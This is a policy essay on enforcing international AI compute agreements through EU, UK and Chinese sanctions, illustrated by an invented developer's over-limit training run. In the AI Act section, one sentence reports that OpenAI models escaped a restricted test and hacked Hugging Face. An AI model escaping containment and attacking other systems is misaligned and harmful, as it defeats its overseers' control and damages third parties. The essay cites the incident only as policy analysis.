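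Other proposals target computers more than money. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that let AI chips run, making chips switch themselves off, or restricting the violator's trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would give a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause a project. The National Interest's *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI*, a commentary on military AI, favours sanctions on "irresponsible actors", including those in allied countries, but these would be American sanctions.

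*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and only two include financial intelligence. The comparison covers technical controls but not penalties, so it doesn't show how many of the eight would allow sanctions. It suggests that people who design these agreements expect to find and stop violators mainly through hardware.

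Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, doubts that the usual penalties would make the strongest states comply. Unless signatories can switch off each other's AI infrastructure, Finke expects "only minor material factors" to bind these states, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Four kinds of violator

The six tests of capacity (decision, reach, control, detection, punishment and cost) give different results for different violators. The ratings below are judgements and assume that the EU and the UK have already passed the necessary laws.

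| Violator | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in a small or middle-sized state | Strong if it borrows, banks or sells in Europe, but slow | Moderate, and faster than the EU | Strong if it needs Chinese parts, loans or customers, otherwise weak |
| A small or middle-sized state | Strong if it saves in euros or trades with Europe | Moderate alone, useful beside the EU | Strong against a debtor, otherwise weak |
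| China or a Chinese company | Weak against the state, moderate against a company with European business | Weak against the state, moderate against a company that uses London | Full control of the company, no check on the state |
| The United States or an American company | Weak through finance, stronger through market rules | Weak | Weak through finance, stronger through export controls |

A company in a small or middle-sized state is the easiest target. European law reaches it through any bank, investor, insurer or customer it has in Europe. Banks' filters will catch payments in its own name, prosecutors can pursue Europeans who help it, and its government can do little to Europe in return. Britain can sanction it quickly, but in the EU a member government whose investors hold stakes in the company could veto the sanctions. Both could fail the test of control, because a company that borrows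 at home and buys its chips in Asia may need nothing from London or Frankfurt. China can decide as fast as Britain, but few foreign AI developers keep money there.

A government has more to lose than a company. If it had $40 billion of reserves in an average mix of currencies, the EU and the UK could together freeze about $10 billion. That is far more than a large training run costs, but the government could still pay for the run with the other $30 billion, so the freeze would have to persuade it to stop. That might not work, since Russia fought on in Ukraine after losing the use of its reserves in Europe. China could freeze little, though it could withhold loans from a government that already owes it money.

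The EU and the UK could not realistically use finance against the Chinese state, mainly because China's retaliation would do them too much harm. China retaliated in July 2026 over export restrictions alone, and freezing Chinese state money would provoke a much harsher response. A single Chinese developer with European customers is a more realistic target, although Beijing could order Chinese banks and suppliers to ignore the sanctions.

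China doesn't need a sanctions law to stop one of its own companies, because it can refuse a licence or tell a state bank to call in a loan. But if the government itself ordered a banned training run, nobody in China would punish it. The MIRI draft requires consensus on the Executive Council to inspect a suspected site, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own soil.

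The United States is the hardest target for all three. European banks need dollar accounts, and European companies rely on American software and cloud services, so an EU asset freeze on a leading American developer would immediately hurt the developer's European customers. The freeze would also need the support of 27 governments that disagree about much smaller disputes with Washington. Britain could decide alone but has even less leverage. China's strongest means of pressure would again be rare earths rather than its sanctions lists.

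If the United States joined a European sanction, dollar clearing would raise most of the ratings in the first two rows. China would still not be an easy target, since even Washington has avoided sanctioning China's largest banks.

### Orvane's training run

Orvane Labs is an invented developer in a middle-sized country outside Europe. Its country has joined an agreement with the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, but Orvane plans a run of 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit. It needs €800 million:

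- It raises €400 million from a bond in euros, €250 million from a bank in the Gulf and €150 million from its own cash.
- It spends €600 million on 20,000 chips and €200 million on a building and power. The chips travel in two equal shipments, both insured in London.

Each chip is about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Orvane gets 40% of that in practice, the times are:

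- 20,000 chips: 10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or 145 days
- 10,000 chips: 289 days
- time for 10,000 chips to pass the legal limit of 10²⁴: just under 3 days

The plan goes like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Investors pay for the bond. Orvane leaves €100 million of the money in Frankfurt. |
| 30 | The Gulf bank pays out half its loan, €125 million. |
| 60 | The first 10,000 chips arrive. |
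| 90 | An employee reports the project to the agreement's inspectors. |
| 110 | Orvane's government refuses an inspection, and the Executive Council calls for sanctions. |
| 135 | The Gulf bank is due to pay the other €125 million. |
| 140 | The second shipment is due to leave. |
| 150 | The run is due to start. |

By day 110 Orvane has spent €450 million and has €225 million left, including the money in Frankfurt. It still needs €350 million for the second shipment and the rest of the building.

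The EU can freeze the €100 million in Frankfurt and stop Orvane from selling another euro bond. But it can't undo the first sale, because the investors have already handed over their money. A freeze would block the interest Orvane owes them, so Orvane would keep their money and have an excuse not to pay. The EU therefore has the most power over the bond before it is sold.

Britain can forbid London insurers to cover the second shipment and London banks to handle the payment for it. This might delay Orvane by only a few weeks, because a single cargo of chips fits on a few aircraft, and an insurer in Dubai or Orvane's own government could take on the risk. Shipowners who need continuous cover that every port accepts depend on London much more than Orvane does.

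The Gulf bank breaks no European law by lending to Orvane. The EU could threaten to ban transactions with it, as it has done to foreign banks that helped Russia, and Britain could threaten to list it. At a 3% margin, the whole loan would earn the bank €7.5 million a year. If its business in euros and sterling earns €60 million a year, a one-in-eight chance of losing that business for a year would cancel out that profit. A commercial bank would probably withhold the second €125 million. A state-owned bank might still lend it if its government wanted a share in the model.

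China could list Orvane under its existing laws, perhaps within a day. That would stop Chinese firms from selling transformers or network equipment to Orvane, though Orvane could probably buy them elsewhere at a higher price.

If everyone acts before day 135 and the Gulf bank backs out, Orvane has €125 million left. It can spend €50 million to finish the building and €75 million on 2,500 more chips from another dealer. With 12,500 chips, the run takes 231 days. The model is a hundred times over the limit, and the sanctions have therefore delayed it by about three months, plus whatever time Orvane loses finding a dealer and an insurer.

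### The missing law

That result depends on having a sanctions regime, which is the legal basis for listing people over a particular kind of conduct. Neither the EU nor the UK has one for AI agreements. Their cyber sanctions regimes cover attacks on computer systems, so they might apply to a developer whose AI broke into a hospital's network, but not to one that had only trained a model the agreement forbids.

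In Britain, the *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018* allows ministers to create a sanctions regime by regulation. The regulations can take effect as soon as ministers make them, but they lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within 28 days. Officials would still need time to define the offence and write exemptions for hospitals, universities and other customers of the target. Once the regime existed, ministers could list Orvane in a day.

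The EU would need a unanimous foreign-policy decision and a matching regulation. Its chemical weapons sanctions regime suggests how long that might take. Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018. The Council created the regime that October and made the first listings in January 2019, more than ten months after the attack. If the EU started on day 110 and took as long, it would list Orvane around day 430, well after Orvane's original run would have ended on day 295.

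The EU could avoid a veto by using the emergency powers behind its freeze on Russia's reserves. But lawyers already dispute the use of those powers in response to a war on the EU's border, and a single foreign training run would be a weaker reason to use them.

Even with a sanctions regime already in place, there would be little time to act. Finke cites one frontier data centre that took only about four months to build, and a planned gigawatt-sized one that should take 12. The MIRI draft is quick for a treaty, giving an accused government five days to explain itself and 24 hours to admit inspectors, but European sanctions would be slower.

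### Proving what a computer did

A bank can see that a payment went to Kestrel Metals, but not how many operations a chip performed. The EU's courts can annul a listing if the Council lacks solid evidence for it, so the Council would need proof it could show to judges. A British minister needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a Chinese ministry doesn't have to satisfy a court.

The chips are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined search should find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A data centre holding Orvane's first shipment would be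 right at that limit.

A satellite picture also can't show whether chips are being used for a forbidden training run or for something permitted, such as answering customers' questions. The best evidence would come from inspectors, insiders or records on the chips. An intelligence service may have proof but refuse to tell a court how it got it.

The EU and the UK could make their task easier by punishing conduct that is simple to prove. The MIRI draft forbids anyone to keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site, and requires governments to let inspectors in. A lawyer could prove the first breach with delivery notes and the second with evidence that inspectors were refused entry, without estimating the size of a training run.

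Banks could help detect a breach even if a freeze would come too late to stop it. An order for 10,000 chips leaves invoices, insurance papers and a payment of €300 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that private financial data could also indicate that a country is earning large returns from AI. Those returns appear only once the systems are in use, so the data would do more to expose a hidden programme than to prevent one.

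### Developers that don't need a bank

Orvane is vulnerable because it borrows. A technology giant could pay for the same run with profits from advertising or cloud services, and a government could fund it from the defence budget. An asset freeze can still block the company's foreign accounts, but the threat of losing access to lenders would have little effect on it.

Some leading developers do need outside money. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for stock-market listings in October 2026, according to an essay by Kristo Lehtonen that Uuk summarises. A company about to sell shares to pension funds has good reason to avoid a sanctions list. But both companies are American, so the US government has the most power to deter their investors.

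The cost of a breach is also falling. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. A later estimate by Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, puts the gain at about six. If chip prices stayed the same, Orvane's €600 million of chips would shrink like this for a model of equal ability:

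- after two years at a factor of three: €67 million
- after two years at a factor of six: €17 million

A company can raise €17 million privately from a few wealthy individuals. This is partly why the MIRI draft would ban research into better algorithms, since each year's improvements also allow a secret data centre to be smaller.

Chips and cloud services are harder to replace than a bank. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of them, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the exporting country had refused a licence for Orvane's second shipment, Orvane could not have made up for it by finding another insurer or lender.

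ASML gives Europe leverage over this supply chain, but that leverage works slowly. Refusing to sell a machine today affects the chips a factory can make in later years, but does not affect an AI training run that starts next month. Neither Britain nor China has comparable leverage over the most advanced chips.

A financial sanction can sometimes cut off computing too. On OFSI's reading of the law in the Sabre case, a cloud company would probably have to close Orvane's account at a London data centre, and could do so within hours. Orvane could get round this by renting computers in a country that hadn't sanctioned it.

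### The AI Act and China's export controls

Europe's strongest instrument against an AI company may be market regulation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, more than 15 times the total fines OFSI has imposed since it opened.

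The Commission can use these powers without a unanimous Council or a national prosecutor, so the AI Act avoids the two biggest weaknesses of EU sanctions. It also gives Europe a way to act against an American company without relying on the dollar. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where those affected the EU and what they changed afterwards. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

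The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when an AI agreement would need it most. When OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the exemption left it unclear whether the Commission could act. If Orvane finished its run and used the model at home without ever selling it in Europe, the Act would probably not apply. The Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, roughly a quarter of OFSI's staff, and the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

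The EU could close part of the gap by writing an agreement's limits into the AI Act, which would need the approval of a qualified majority of governments and of the European Parliament. It set a small precedent when it ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention and declared that it would apply it to private companies through the Act. Enforcing a treaty this way works only against companies that want European customers, but most of the large American developers do.

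China's tool is export controls, which withhold technology rather than close a market. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

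Beijing could use such controls to stop a Chinese firm from building a cluster for a foreign violator or installing a restricted model there. The controls would not have affected Orvane, which trains its own model on chips from elsewhere. A violator that wanted Chinese AI could also download an open model or pay for access online. The controls would be more effective if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.

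The AI Act is the better tool against a company that sells AI, while the Chinese draft is better against a country that depends on China to build its AI. Neither works against a secret national project that uses its own technology.

### Should an AI agreement rely on finance?

The best argument for finance is that it works on people who are not trying to build dangerous AI. Orvane's founders may care more about their model than about money, but their bondholders, insurers and bankers don't. If they knew in advance that a breach would make Orvane's debt impossible to trade, many would refuse to fund it or would charge much more. If Orvane could never raise the money, it could not start the training run, and the EU would not have to hurry to stop it.

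Sanctions can also target individuals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred may be critical to the most advanced work. A researcher who might lose a London flat, a European bank account and the right to travel has a reason to resign, even if the employer is rich enough to ignore an asset freeze. The threat is weaker for someone who lives in the violating country and plans to stay there.

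Sanctions also give governments an option between a diplomatic protest and an attack on a data centre, which is why the MIRI draft includes them. They can serve that purpose without working every time, as long as other governments don't wait so long for results that the training run finishes.

The main argument against relying on finance is that a model, once trained, is easy to copy. A freeze that leads a country to stop an invasion or sell fewer weapons ends some of the harm, but if a freeze leads Orvane to apologise on day 300, the model still exists and nobody can be sure that Orvane has deleted every copy. Financial sanctions work better as a threat before a training run than as a punishment after it, but the EU has mostly built its sanctions regimes after the event.

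Financial pressure is also weakest against the violators who matter most. It could ruin Orvane, but the American and Chinese developers with the most advanced models have governments that can protect them. If Europe used it often, developers might learn to raise money where Europe can't see it, as Russian importers learned to hide their payments. INSTEX failed partly because companies would not defy the United States for a small market, and European investors might be just as reluctant to enforce an AI agreement that the United States opposed.

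An agreement could avoid some of these problems by using finance to supplement chip controls and by preparing the sanctions early. The EU's chemical weapons regime began with an empty list, and the EU and the UK could pass an AI regime the same way on the day they joined an agreement, defining the offences before listing anyone. Orvane's bankers would then have had to read the rules before day 0.
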